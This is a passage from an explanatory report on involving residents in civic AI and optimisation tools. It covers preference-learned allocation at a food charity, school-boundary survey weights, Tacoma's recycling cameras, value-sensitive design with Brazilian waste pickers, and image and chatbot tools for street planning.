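| First | 5 days, 10 minutes | 20 days, 25 minutes | Option 2 | a is greater than b |
| Second | 5 days, 10 minutes | 15 days, 40 minutes | Option 1 | a is less than 3b |

In the first question, the participant accepts 15 more minutes of driving to reach a recipient that has waited 15 days longer, so a day of waiting must count for more than a minute of driving. In the second, the participant refuses to drive 30 more minutes to reach one that has waited 10 days longer, so a day must count for less than three minutes. Further questions narrow the range.

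Real answers are sometimes inconsistent, so statisticians usually treat each choice as a matter of probability. One common formula is:

probability of choosing option 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of option 2 − score of option 1))

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the options in the first question score 0 and 1.5, and the formula gives option 2 an 82% chance of being chosen. The computer searches for the values of a and b that make the participant's whole set of answers most likely. Developers also use people's choices between pairs of pictures to tune image models.

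### Combining the votes

When a new donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients. A Borda count then turns the rankings into points. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose the models of a donor, a volunteer and a staff member rank three food pantries:

| Pantry | Donor's model | Volunteer's model | Staff member's model | Points |
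|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1st (2) | 3rd (0) | 2nd (1) | 3 |
| East | 2nd (1) | 2nd (1) | 1st (2) | 4 |
| South | 3rd (0) | 1st (2) | 3rd (0) | 2 |

East gets the food. Counting only first places would have produced a three-way tie, but East wins the Borda count because no model ranked it last.

A drawback of that preference for compromise is that whoever draws up the list of eligible recipients can affect the result without changing anybody's model. Suppose that two models rank the pantries in the order North, East, South, and the other ranks them East, South, North. North and East tie with four points each. Then a fourth pantry, West, is added. The first two models rank it last, and the other ranks it just above North. A first place is now worth three points, so North has six points and East has seven. East wins, although two of the three models prefer North and none ranks West above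 East.

### Results and limits of WeBuildAI

The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. The abstract of *WeBuildAI* also reports that taking part raised their awareness of how algorithms work, that the process was fairer and that the algorithm distributed donations better. Building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been making decisions, which a survey of favourite recipients would probably not have done.

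These results are encouraging, but whether they are an improvement depends on the measure. Sending more food to poor areas is better if need matters most, but a volunteer who cares mainly about driving time might disagree. Participants' confidence in their own models also does not show whether people outside the study would accept the combined rule. The recipients were organisations, so the people who eat the food had at most an indirect say.

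A model can only weigh the features somebody put into the comparisons. If the Boston survey had offered pairs of schedules without mentioning childcare, it would have missed the civil rights groups' objection, just as the original did. People's views may also change after they answer, as a researcher interviewed for Delgado's review found, so a charity would need to repeat the questions from time to time. And if some groups' models count for more than others', someone has to choose those weights too.

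The method suits a charity better than a school district. A charity makes the same kind of decision repeatedly with different options, and it can't hold a meeting about every delivery. Boston was choosing one schedule, so families could have compared a few complete schedules themselves, without needing models to vote for them.

### Weights from a survey in Winston-Salem

A more recent project tried to get the weights for its optimiser from thousands of residents. Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools, in North Carolina, wanted to redraw the boundaries that assign each address to a school, mainly to make transport more efficient and improve the mix of richer and poorer students. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that redrew 67 boundaries, affecting more than 50,000 students. Its objective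 combined driving distance, each school's social mix, the compactness of the boundaries and whether classmates stayed together when they moved up to the next school.

More than 8,400 people answered a survey that asked them to rank six factors in deciding which school a student should attend. The researchers set weights for three of these factors at each school, namely driving distance, social mix and keeping classmates together. Each factor's weight was the share of respondents connected with that school who ranked it above the other two. More than half of the responses came from white residents, but about a third of the district's students are white, so the researchers adjusted the shares to match each school's racial make-up.

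They then compared plans that used the survey's weights with plans that gave every goal equal weight:

| Average driving distance | Existing boundaries | Equal weights | Survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 2.20 miles | 2.12 miles | 2.12 miles |
| Middle | 3.35 miles | 3.07 miles | 3.08 miles |
| High | 4.03 miles | 3.94 miles | 3.94 miles |

The survey made almost no difference. The measure of segregation between poorer and other students was the same to two decimal places under both sets of weights at all three levels. Schools whose respondents cared more about a goal did not make significantly more progress on it.

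Guan and colleagues suggest that the weights made little difference because of geography and the constraints. Many of the schools where respondents most wanted a better social mix are close together in the city centre, so moving the boundaries between them changes little. Similarly, in the bus example, plan B would still win if w were raised from 0.5 to 0.8. An authority that asks residents for weights should first test whether any plausible answer would change the plan, and tell them if none would.

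Residents also had no say over the factors they ranked highest. A school's academic grade received the most first-place rankings, and special programmes and activities ranked highly at many schools. The researchers left both out because the district can improve a school's results or move a programme, so a boundary plan shouldn't treat them as fixed. That is reasonable, but it meant residents were weighting goals that many of them considered secondary.

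District staff had a clearer effect. After seeing an early set of boundaries, one staff member asked whether the plan could split up groups of classmates no more often than the existing boundaries did. The researchers added this as a constraint, and it applied to two of the three draft maps the project's steering committee released. The staff member could react to an actual plan, while the survey respondents had ranked general goals before there was one.

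Residents could comment once the three drafts came out, and they sent more than 4,000 responses in the first several weeks. The district plans to introduce new boundaries in the 2027-28 school year, according to *WS/FCS boundary notices bring school and transportation decisions for families* (Montgomery, 2026). Comparing those boundaries with the drafts would be a better test of residents' influence than counting the responses.

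The Winston-Salem project is about school planning, and travel is only one of its goals. Neither it nor the work in Boston and San Francisco documents a case from 2025 or 2026 in which residents chose the weights for a bus network or a set of traffic signals.

### Stating preferences after seeing the options

Some researchers now want residents, like staff, to see possible plans before settling on their preferences. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a paper on designing school zones, observes that people often struggle to state their preferences before they have seen which zones are feasible. It proposes a loop in which the optimiser draws zones, people revise their preferences in response, and the optimiser draws again.

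A language model could run a similar loop in conversation. A parent might give it a constraint, such as no school starting before 8:30, or a goal, such as few changes. Drossman and colleagues tested chatbots that translate such wishes into mathematics, using a simplified San Francisco problem with ten schools and three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. In nearly 3,500 conversations, the chatbots found the best schedule for the person's preferences 65% of the time, compared with 17% when they had only a single exchange.

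In these tests, other language models played the parents, principals and officials. Each had a fixed set of preferences that the researchers could check the answer against. Real parents may not have settled preferences, and may trust a chatbot less. Each conversation also served only one decision-maker, so a city that held thousands of them would get thousands of preferred schedules and would still need a vote, a Borda count or a council decision to choose one.

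## Co-design workshops and the case of waste collection

Residents who compare finished plans can say which one they prefer, but they have no chance to point out that the city has misunderstood the problem. Co-design can let them do this, usually through a series of workshops that starts with the problem. Waste services have used both approaches. Tacoma, Washington, bought AI cameras to change how its residents recycle, while in Brazil some waste pickers, who earn a living by collecting or sorting recyclable material, have helped design the systems they work with.

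### Recycling cameras in Tacoma

Esparza's *How Tacoma uses AI-enabled truck-mounted smart cameras to improve recycling* reports that about 22% of what goes into the city's recycling bins belongs in the rubbish. In August 2025 the city began a two-year trial of cameras that photograph the material as it enters the truck. A program picks out items that don't belong, such as certain plastic bags, and the city posts the household a card with a picture of the mistake. The supplier, Prairie Robotics, uses GPS data to find the right address, as City of Medicine Hat's *City using AI technology to find contaminants in green organics carts* explains for a similar scheme in Canada. If Tacoma's staff can't confirm which bin an item came from, they send a more general card.

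Esparza writes that the cameras should eventually cover most of the 57,000 residents who receive Tacoma's waste services. That figure probably counts customer accounts, since the city has more than 200,000 people. The trial started with one truck and will reach seven by June 2027.

The City of Tacoma (2025) announced the project without mentioning any consultation. Its web page on the cameras, *Recycling in Tacoma*, doesn't mention any either, although it invites residents to fill in a survey about what the city's recycling centre should accept. The city may have consulted people without saying so. The only local requirement on record came from the city itself. In *Tacoma Tests AI-Enabled Curbside Recycling Cameras* (Quinn, 2025), the supplier's chief executive says Tacoma wanted its route supervisors to be able to monitor contamination in their own areas.

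Residents got little notice. The announcement came out on 1 August and said the first postcards would arrive that month. Olympia, also in Washington, planned to send a card about its own cameras to thousands of selected households before the cameras came into use, according to Waste Advantage's *Olympia WA Launching High Tech Curbside Recycling Program*.

The privacy terms are more generous. The Star's *US city officials to use AI cameras to check recycling bin* (2025) reports that Preston Peck, an analyst for the city, said the system blurs faces and number plates before it uploads a picture, and that the city will store the data in the United States and won't sell or share it. The city has also promised not to charge fees or penalties, but only during the trial, and Peck gave no date for deleting the pictures. Quinn reports that some of the supplier's other customers send a formal warning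 letter after three mistakes. Greensboro, North Carolina, uses similar cameras to find rule-breakers, and Rhino Times mentions concerns among privacy advocates. Tacoma's residents have until the review in June 2027 to ask what will happen to the pictures and the penalties afterwards.

### Evidence that the postcards work

Tacoma's web page still gave no contamination results in late November 2026. In East Lansing, Michigan, a 24-week trial with the same supplier cut contamination by nearly a quarter in some households, according to *East Lansing finds an intelligent solution to household recycling errors* (2024). A similar fall across Tacoma would cut its contamination rate from 22% to about 17%. But if those East Lansing households had the worst contamination at the start, they would probably have improved a little without the trial.

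The best evidence comes from San José, California, where city staff, rather than cameras, inspected recycling carts and left tags reading "Oops" or "Good Job". In a randomised trial, contamination was 19% lower one to two weeks after a single round of tagging, according to Bloomberg Cities Idea Exchange's *Recycling Contamination*. The effect may not last. Grand Rapids, Michigan, cut contamination by 37% with eight weeks of tagging, but The Recycling Partnership, a non-profit that worked with the city, says the rate then began to rise slowly. Grand Rapids had also refused to empty carts with repeated mistakes, so the original fall can't be attributed to education alone.

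Because Tacoma is adding the trucks in phases, it could run a better test by choosing at random which routes get postcards first. On the other routes, the cameras would record contamination but the city would not send postcards yet. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because the program is learning to recognise new items. Suppose a route has 100 wrong items a day and the program detects 60 of them. A year later, residents have cut the number to 80, but the improved program detects 72. Recorded contamination would have risen 20% even though actual contamination fell 20%.

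### Deciding whether to build anything

A postcard can reduce sorting mistakes only if people make them because they don't know the rules. If a family's rubbish bin is too small and the overflow goes into the recycling, the family needs a bigger bin. The city should find out why people make mistakes before it chooses a technology.

The *Situate AI Guidebook* is a toolkit for that early discussion. Anna Kawakami and four colleagues designed it with public officials, AI developers, front-line workers and community advocates in the United States, and published it in 2024. Its questions cover a proposed system's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of its data and model, and how the organisation would govern it. For recycling cameras, a discussion of the goals might bring up the small bins. A discussion of the data might reveal that many households share a bin,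 so a picture can't show who made the mistake. When discussing governance, participants would have to decide who answers a resident who receives a neighbour's postcard. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026) presents a newer toolkit, meant to help people consider the values behind an idea for an AI system alongside its possible harms.

Such a discussion is pointless if the city can no longer say no. In 2023, two years before the first postcards, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced Tacoma's $1.8 million grant under a programme for recycling education. By then the city might have found it difficult to spend the money on bigger bins, so the best time to ask residents was before it applied for the grant.

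Toolkits can also leave out the people they are supposed to help. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of AI ethics toolkits, recommended more support for working with people without a technical background, and for staff who need to persuade their managers to allow the time. It pointed to one exception, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives community groups material for their own campaigns. Residents may find that more useful than a guidebook that only officials can decide to use.

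### Recruiting people and mapping the problem

Suppose a city is considering cameras like Tacoma's and decides to hold a series of workshops before signing anything. It starts by listing the people the system would affect, including tenants who share bins, people who read little English and the crews on the trucks. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for deliberation about AI systems, recommends recording this list with the reasons for including each group. It also recommends a document that sets out the scope of the discussion and how much authority it has, so that residents would know before they attend whether they can reject the cameras.

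Recruitment often fails because the city issues an open invitation. The people who come to a meeting about recycling probably sort their waste carefully already, and may not know why their neighbours don't. Inviting randomly chosen households, paying participants and providing interpreters would help. The $18,000 estimated earlier for three meetings with 40 residents would be 1% of Tacoma's grant.

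Next, the facilitators interview participants at home and ride with a crew, because people leave things out when they describe a routine from memory. But a short visit can simply confirm what the visitors already believed. At a recycling cooperative in Brasília, a university team at first thought most workers lacked the skills to use an app. A year later, the team found them routinely photographing scales and sending the pictures over WhatsApp.

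In the first workshop, the group might draw a plastic bag's journey from the shop to the sorting plant and mark each point where somebody could have kept it out of the recycling. A resident may point to the small rubbish bin, a driver to the lids that blow open, and a plant worker to the machine that the bags jam. Facilitators often make the mistake of arriving with the answer. If the workshop is titled "How can we educate households?", participants will spend little time discussing the bins.

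### From paper prototypes to requirements

If the group still wants cameras, it can test the idea with scenarios and paper prototypes. A scenario is a short story about somebody using the system or living with it, such as a tenant who gets a postcard about nappies that the family upstairs threw away. A paper prototype is a rough version that people can draw on and throw away. For this project, it could be five different postcards and a sketch of the screen where staff review the pictures. Participants are more willing to criticise a sketch than a finished product, and the developers have less work to redo when they do.

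The risk is that participants will discuss only how the postcard looks, just as most projects in Delgado's review let participants shape the interface but not the system's purpose. One of the five prototypes should therefore be a letter offering a bigger rubbish bin, with no camera.

Developers can't program a complaint, so someone has to turn what people said into requirements, which are statements precise enough to test. In the invented workshops, the result might look like this:

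| What a resident says | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "Four flats use our bin" | The system sends no postcard to an address with a shared bin | Staff compare 200 postcards with the list of shared bins |
| "I don't want people looking through my rubbish" | The camera blurs everything except the wrong item before uploading a picture, and the city deletes the picture after 30 days | An outside auditor inspects the stored pictures |
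| "My mother can't read this" | The postcard makes sense without its English text | Ten people who read no English explain what it asks them to do |

Much of a resident's meaning can be lost at this step. A developer could turn the second statement into "staff need a password to see the pictures", a sensible precaution that does nothing about the staff who have the password. Keeping the resident's words next to the requirement makes the loss easier to notice, and asking that resident to approve the wording is better still. The third statement matters in Tacoma, which publishes its recycling guides in nine languages.

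### Testing and reporting back

Testing covers both the technology and people's reactions to it. If the system sends 1,000 postcards a week and gets the address right 98% of the time, 20 households a week will receive a postcard about somebody else's waste. The workshop participants can say whether that is acceptable, but they know the project too well to judge whether the postcard is clear, so the city also needs testers who have never heard of it. Cities often test too late, after they have signed the contract and spent the money.

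Finally, the city reports back. *Deciding how to respond* recommends an argument log, a structured record of arguments and counter-arguments. The city could add a column showing whether it adopted, changed or rejected each proposal, and why.

Accounts of participation often mix documented changes with hoped-for benefits. *Enhancing Citizen Participation in Citizen-Centered Smart Cities* (Landa Oregi, Urra-Uriarte et al., 2025) analyses two European projects, URBANAGE, which developed digital tools for planning age-friendly cities, and drOp, which dealt with the renovation of social housing districts. Both used human-centred design, which starts from people's needs and repeatedly tests ideas with them. The projects had different aims and worked with different groups, but met similar obstacles to making people aware of the work and involving them meaningfully, which suggests that the obstacles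 don't come from one group or topic. The abstract also credits participation with valuable insights and a stronger foundation for fair urban development, but doesn't name a feature of either project that changed. A documented change would be, for example, a layer of benches added to a walking map after older testers had asked for one.

### Value-sensitive design

Workshops produce requirements that conflict. One resident wants the camera to blur everything, while another wants proof that the plastic bag was really theirs. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, is a method for dealing with such conflicts openly. It consists of three investigations, which designers repeat as they learn more:

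- conceptual: they list the people a system affects, including those who never use it, and the values at stake, such as privacy or fairness
- empirical: they use interviews, observation and workshops to find out what those values mean to people and where they clash
- technical: they design features that support the values, or check whether existing features undermine them

A value such as privacy is too vague to guide a design, since it could justify anything from a password to having no camera. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel therefore proposed a step between values and design requirements, the norm, which states what ought to happen. For the recycling cameras, privacy might lead to the norm that the city should collect only what it needs to identify a mistake, and that norm might lead to the requirement that the camera blur everything else. Anyone who objects to the blurring can then say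 whether they disagree with the value, the norm or the requirement.

The method's main weakness is that designers do most of the interpreting. They decide which remarks count as a concern for privacy and which value should give way, so they may record their own preferences as stakeholder values. Most studies also stop before a proper technical investigation, according to Anne Gerdes and Tove Frandsen's 2023 review of almost three decades of value-sensitive design.

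### A data system for waste pickers in Brasília

The cooperative in Brasília, Recicla Mais, is a good test of the method because its workers and managers distrusted each other. Workers sort recyclable material from a conveyor belt into bags by type, and their pay depends largely on the weight. By 2025 they were sending a photo of the scale to the cooperative's leader, who copied the number into a notebook. The financial administrator later typed it into a spreadsheet. Some workers suspected that managers were changing the figures, but the managers attributed the suspicion to gossip.

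Universities in Brazil, Denmark, the Netherlands and Portugal had been working on digital tools for the cooperatives through a project called Egalitarian. Most of the early ideas came from engineering students who had spent little time with the workers. Workers at Centcoop, another waste pickers' organisation, never adopted a system based on QR codes because they found it hard to understand and irrelevant to their work.

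A designer from Aalborg University in Denmark then used value-sensitive design to plan a replacement, EcoSistema. It is a data system, not AI, although the plan includes predictive tools for comparing buyers' prices and sharing out tasks. The designer observed the work in January 2024 and took part in workshops in Copenhagen and Brazil. In March 2025 the team held separate discussions with five to ten waste pickers and with two managers, so that the workers could talk without their managers in the room. Weekly online design meetings ran until June, but most participants were students.

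The requirements came from several sources:

| Who raised it | What they wanted | Proposed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Waste pickers | To follow their own results without interference | An app with each worker's approved weights and earnings |
| Waste pickers | An app that is easy to use | Voice assistance and a simple mode |
| The March 2025 discussions | A way to contact the university project, anonymously if necessary | Messages with or without a name |
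| Managers | To be the only people who can edit records | View-only access for workers |
| Managers | An overview of production | A large screen with live results |
| The designer | To protect workers from pressure and rivalry | An option to hide one's name or results on the screen |

After watching people work, the designer added another feature: the scale prints a ticket for every bag, because the waste pickers trusted paper records they could see. This makes the process slower than sending a photo, but the designer accepted the delay because both sides cared more about trust and accuracy than speed.

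The design deals only partly with the workers' main suspicion. Workers are paid for each bag by weight multiplied by the price per kilogram, and they doubted the prices as well as the weights. Managers didn't want to publish prices, which change often and could set off competition with other cooperatives. A worker shown 40 kilograms and 20 reais in EcoSistema, for example, could work out that the cooperative had used a price of 0.50 reais per kilogram, but not whether the buyer had paid 0.60. The system would also log every change to a record, but only the chief administrator, at first someone from the university project, could read the log. A worker who suspected a manager of altering a number would still have to ask an outsider to check.

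The project stopped at the design stage. It produced a list of proposed features, some of which clearly came from the waste pickers, but the expected benefits, such as more trust and a stronger sense of belonging, remain predictions. The designer evaluated the plan by counting how often each value appeared among its features, and concluded that the plan reflected the workers' priorities. But the designer had also decided which values each feature supported, so the evaluation was hardly independent.

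### Two attempts in São Paulo

The workers at Recicla Mais already belonged to an organisation that could invite them to a meeting. Most of São Paulo's waste pickers work alone on the streets, which made them much easier for the city to leave out. In *Dilemmas of Co-production*, Rosaldo (2022) compares two attempts to run recycling there jointly with waste pickers. Neither involved AI, but both got well beyond the design stage.

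The first began in 1982, when nuns from a Catholic charity started working with eight homeless men who sold cardboard, paper and scrap metal. Over several years the men tried ways to improve their work, such as sharing tools and selling their material together, and protested when the city tried to criminalise waste picking. In 1989 they founded Coopamare, Brazil's first cooperative of waste pickers. It then negotiated space, equipment, technical support and service contracts from the city, and helped inspire 70 more organisations in São Paulo over the next decade. Members could still decide when and where to work. Rosaldo credits the initiative with moderately better incomes and conditions for hundreds of people, though the evidence is anecdotal.

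The second attempt, in the early 2000s, was bigger. The city created an official recycling route and hired private companies to collect the material, which had been the waste pickers' job. In exchange, it set up new cooperatives where people would sort the material on assembly lines. These produced about 1,500 jobs, but 93% went to people who had never been waste pickers. Rosaldo uses an estimate of 20,000 street waste pickers in the city, so the remaining 105 or so jobs went to roughly 0.5% of them. Even if every job had gone to a street waste picker, the cooperatives would have had room for only 7.5%. Many of those left on the streets said their incomes had fallen because they had to compete with the official trucks.

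Estimates of the number of street waste pickers range from 10,000 to 38,000, but the conclusion holds for all of them, since 105 people would be between 0.3% and 1.1% of the total. The new jobs helped people who needed them. The largest group of workers in the cooperatives was black women who headed households, and Rosaldo calls creating jobs for them "an immensely worthy project". A city that counted only the new jobs could therefore have reported a success and missed the failure to employ street waste pickers.

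Rosaldo attributes the difference to voice, the ability to make demands that influential people hear, and power, the ability to make those people act on them. In the first attempt, waste pickers developed their own proposals by experiment, and a sympathetic mayor carried them out. In the second, the city invited them to forums with officials, companies and charities, where consultants' technical expertise counted for more. Officials then prioritized waste companies and property developers.

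This explanation is convincing, partly because both attempts took place in the same city under mayors from the same party. Rosaldo also spent 14 months on the research and surveyed all 21 formal cooperatives. But the jobs themselves were part of the problem. Assembly lines need fixed shifts, and many waste pickers can't or don't want to keep to a schedule, so some might have turned the jobs down however much power they had. They could also have told the city this in advance. The first attempt was also much smaller, and its few hundred beneficiaries were only a small share of the city's waste pickers.

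One of UN-Habitat's 12 recommendations in *Including Waste Pickers in Metropolitan Waste Management* (Bozzi, 2025) is to bring waste pickers, recycling companies, authorities and community representatives together for discussions. São Paulo's second attempt used much the same format, so such discussions are clearly not enough on their own. Two of the other recommendations might have made more difference there. One is to strengthen waste pickers' own associations, which would let them prepare proposals before they meet the consultants. The other is to survey waste pickers and map their routes before setting goals. A yearly count of how many new cooperative members had come from the streets would have revealed the problem long before 2017.

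## AI tools for consulting residents about streets and public space

Co-design workshops are slow and reach only a few dozen people. Many participants can describe a better street but can't draw one, and officials may struggle to read comments from thousands of other residents. Researchers have therefore built AI tools that turn residents' ideas into pictures, answer questions about a plan or sort written comments. This is mostly AI for participation, because residents use the tools to discuss a street, not the AI itself. In Montreal, residents also helped to train the models, so that work is also participation for AI.

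### Pictures from residents' descriptions

A text-to-image model learns from millions of captioned pictures. When someone types a description, known as a prompt, the model starts with random dots and changes them step by step until they form a picture that fits the words.

In *WeDesign*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) tested the WeDesign image-generation platform at a half-day workshop in Montreal with 14 residents, five urban architects and five computer scientists. Each of five mixed groups discussed a type of place, such as a suburban park, and typed a prompt into the platform. Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 image model, then produced four pictures. The group marked the ones it liked, changed the prompt and tried again, sometimes adding a "negative prompt" that listed things to leave out. The groups wrote about 440 prompts, enough for some 1,760 pictures.

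Participants found the workshop livelier than a presentation, and some of the unrequested details in the model's pictures were useful. For example, a picture could include a wooden bench that nobody had requested, and the group would ask for wooden benches in its next prompt. But the workshop had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the pictures led to better ideas than pencils and paper would have.

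The AI-generated pictures were weakest on details that matter to disabled people. One group asked for "wheelchair-friendly benches" and got wheelchairs scattered around the scene. The model seldom adjusted the slope of a ramp or the space beside a bench. It also gave more generic results for French prompts, so French speakers often discussed a place in French and wrote the prompt in English. Groups had to regenerate the whole picture to correct one detail.

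### Redrawing a real street

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoDesignAI*, describe a website that starts from a photograph of an actual street. It works in rounds:

1. Residents join an online room, choose a place in Google Street View and save the view.
2. Each resident writes what they would change.
3. When everyone has written something, an AI facilitator built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarises the discussion. Residents can also consult an AI planner and an AI designer.
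4. The program turns the discussion into four to six short instructions, such as adding shaded seats along a busy pavement, which residents can edit.
5. An image model applies the instructions to the photograph and keeps the original camera angle. If residents disagree with the result, they start another round.

Having the AI facilitator wait for everyone to reply stops the fastest typist from dominating, though one silent participant can hold up the rest. The developers' standing instructions to the AI affect the result more. They require it to find common ground or propose a compromise when ideas conflict. This suits a disagreement about where to put a bench, but not one between a wheelchair user who needs a clear pavement and a café owner who wants tables on it, because a half-blocked pavement may still be impassable.

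The developers also exclude policy, cost and governance from the instructions for the picture. If a resident thought the city should spend the money on buses instead, the final image would not show that view.

The developers have demonstrated CoDesignAI in a session between two residents. One wanted containers for piled-up rubbish, and the other wanted benches and planters. The developers have not yet run a pilot, so nobody knows how well the tool would work with 20 people who disagree.

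### A chatbot that asks questions

Most consultation websites collect comments without replying to them. *Facilitating Urban Participation Project with Generative AI to Support Citizen Engagement* describes a chatbot that Borchers, Uba and colleagues built at the University of Hamburg, which replies to each comment and asks a follow-up question. The chatbot sends OpenAI's GPT-4 the resident's message, the conversation so far and a fixed text describing the project, the chatbot's role and its likely users.

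The researchers asked 24 people to comment on an invented urban project twice, once with the chatbot and once with a similar page that only recorded comments. Half started with each version. Afterwards, 23 of the 24 preferred the chatbot, although they found both versions easy to use. One participant called the follow-up questions "a bit exhausting" but said the real idea had emerged only because of them. Seven complained that the chatbot tended to repeat what they had written and added little.

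Participants also thought the chatbot had improved their contributions, rating this 4.96 out of 6 on average. Planners might not agree, so a better test would be to give them the comments from both versions, without revealing which came from the chatbot, and ask which were more useful.

A chatbot that gives wrong information about a plan, for example by telling residents that a road will stay open when it won't, could do more harm than one that repeats itself. Borchers and colleagues recommend connecting the chatbot to the project's documents and having it cite its sources so that residents can check its answers.

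### Sorting thousands of comments

Comment-analysis software removes duplicates, groups comments by topic or sentiment and summarises each group. In *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024) interviewed seven politicians and 13 public servants in Chile and Uruguay, eight of whom had experience with such tools. The politicians wanted software that would show voters a fair and modern process, while the public servants wanted to work through comments faster and with more empathy. Neither group could clearly identify who should deal with the consequences of careless use, which is worrying because mistakes in a summary are easy to miss.

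Suppose a city receives 2,000 comments about a new square, of which 1,400 ask for trees, 560 for cafés and 40 for an entrance without steps. A short summary of the most common requests would drop the 40, although some of those people may be unable to enter the square otherwise. If an official checked a random 100 comments against the summary, the sample would include only two of the 40 on average, with about a one-in-eight chance of including none. The city could instead publish every topic with its number of comments and a link to the originals, and search separately for comments about access.

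A city may not need software to read 2,000 comments. At two minutes each, one person could read them in about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. Reading 20,000 would take about four months, which makes the case for software much stronger. Human readers are also selective. Guridi and colleagues note that officials facing a large volume already favour the comments they consider substantive, and that critics think they dismiss too many.

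Another approach is to have residents vote on each other's comments. Tang (2026), in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, describes Polis, a tool in which people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike, then highlights statements that have support in several groups. For example, suppose it finds one group of 800 people and another of 200:

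| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone agrees | Product of the two groups' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Close it to cars on Sundays | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple count puts the full closure first, but multiplying the groups' shares puts the Sunday closure first, so the larger group can't win on numbers alone. This protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to identify them as a group. The software might miss the 40 people who need a step-free entrance, because they might have nothing else in common.

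Taiwan used Polis when ride-sharing rules divided the public. Proposals with broad support were discussed with the affected groups and then used in developing regulations. This was a real decision, though a national one, and Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan who took part in the process, is not a neutral source. WeDesign, CoDesignAI and the Hamburg chatbot are prototypes, and their developers report no city decision that relied on them. Polis is also technically the simplest of the four, since it doesn't generate summaries or images.

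### Scoring Montreal's streets

Street Review, a project in Montreal, used residents' judgements to train a model that estimates how streets look to different groups (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025). The researchers contacted more than 100 community organisations and interviewed 28 residents about what makes a public space work for them. They drew four criteria from the interviews: accessibility, practicality, aesthetics and inclusivity. Twelve of the residents then looked at two pictures of each of 60 places on 20 streets and rated them from 1 to 4 on each criterion. They also discussed their ratings in groups and agreed on shared ones.

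To score a new picture, one model labels each pixel as pavement, building, wall, vegetation and so on. A second model, trained on the residents' ratings, uses the labels and colours to predict a score for each criterion. It predicts separate scores for six groups, including older women and people with impaired mobility, and also predicts the shared ratings. The researchers ran the models on about 45,000 photographs from Mapillary, a public collection of street images, and mapped the results.

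On test pictures, the predictions explained 89% of the variation in the ratings, but the test covered only nine places, 15% of the total. The researchers had about 250 pictures of each place, taken by rotating the camera, and gave all of them the same ratings. *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani's doctoral thesis, acknowledges that the resulting 15,000 pictures therefore contain only 60 independent examples.

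The model's predictions also differed from the residents' views. Residents had reacted strongly to greenery, but vegetation had little effect on the predictions. In the residents' ratings, inclusivity was correlated about equally with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54). In the model's predictions for the city, it was correlated more strongly with aesthetics (0.64) than with accessibility (0.51), so an attractive street with steps might be rated too high for inclusivity. The model handled cultural symbols poorly, and a photograph can't show whether people are harassed on a street.

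Central districts scored higher than the outskirts, which fits what residents said about missing infrastructure. But dark, blurred and distorted photographs were also more common in the outskirts, so photo quality may explain some of the gap. A city should inspect the streets in person before spending money based on the map. The thesis also rules out using the scores for surveillance or punitive enforcement.

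### Tuning an image generator on residents' choices

In a related project, *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried to make an image generator draw the kinds of public space that Montreal residents prefer. They worked with 30 community organisations for two years. Workshop participants suggested 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, then helped to merge and rank them, which produced six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Residents therefore helped to define what counted as better, which few of the projects in Delgado's review allowed.

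The tuning used pairwise comparisons, like the food charity's allocation rule:

1. The original model, Stable Diffusion XL, generates several pictures from the same prompt. Residents wrote 440 of the prompts, apparently at the WeDesign workshop, and a language model wrote about 2,900 more.
2. A resident sees two of the pictures and three of the six criteria. For each criterion, the resident moves a slider towards the better picture or leaves it in the middle.
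3. The researchers combine the answers into one winner by majority vote. They don't use neutral answers.
4. A computer adjusts the numbers inside the model to make it more likely to produce the winner and less likely to produce the loser.
5. The computer repeats this over thousands of pairs and keeps comparing the model with the original, so that it doesn't change too much.

The method, called direct preference optimization, uses a formula similar to the charity's:

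probability of the resident's choice = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β(gain for winner − gain for loser))

Each gain measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the tuned model is than the original to produce that picture. Before tuning, both gains are zero and the probability is 50%. If tuning raises β × (gain for winner − gain for loser) to 2, the probability becomes 88%. A higher β keeps the model closer to the original. An image generator's gains are too complicated to calculate exactly, so the computer estimates them by adding noise to each picture and measuring how well the model removes it.

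The majority vote in step 3 can work against the people the project was most meant to include. Suppose a resident prefers the left picture for comfort and invitingness but the right one for accessibility, because the left one has steps. The left picture wins two to one, and the tuned model becomes more likely to draw steps.

Only 18 people made the 35,510 comparisons used to tune the model, averaging almost 2,000 each. The published total of 37,710 also includes comparisons from the test. The tuned model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but it didn't consistently draw ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

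### What the neutral answers mean

In the test, participants compared pictures from the tuned model with pictures from the original. The LIVS paper gives a total of 2,200 judgements, but its rounded results add up to 2,100, which is also the total in the thesis:

| Answer | Judgements | Share of all | Share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model better | 700 | 33% | 70% |
| Original better | 300 | 14% | 30% |
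| Neither | 1,100 | 52% | not counted |

When participants had a preference, they chose the tuned model 70% of the time. But they noticed an improvement in only a third of all cases, which is the figure a city would want when deciding whether to pay for tuning. After subtracting the cases where they preferred the original model, the net gain was 400 judgements, or 19 in every 100.

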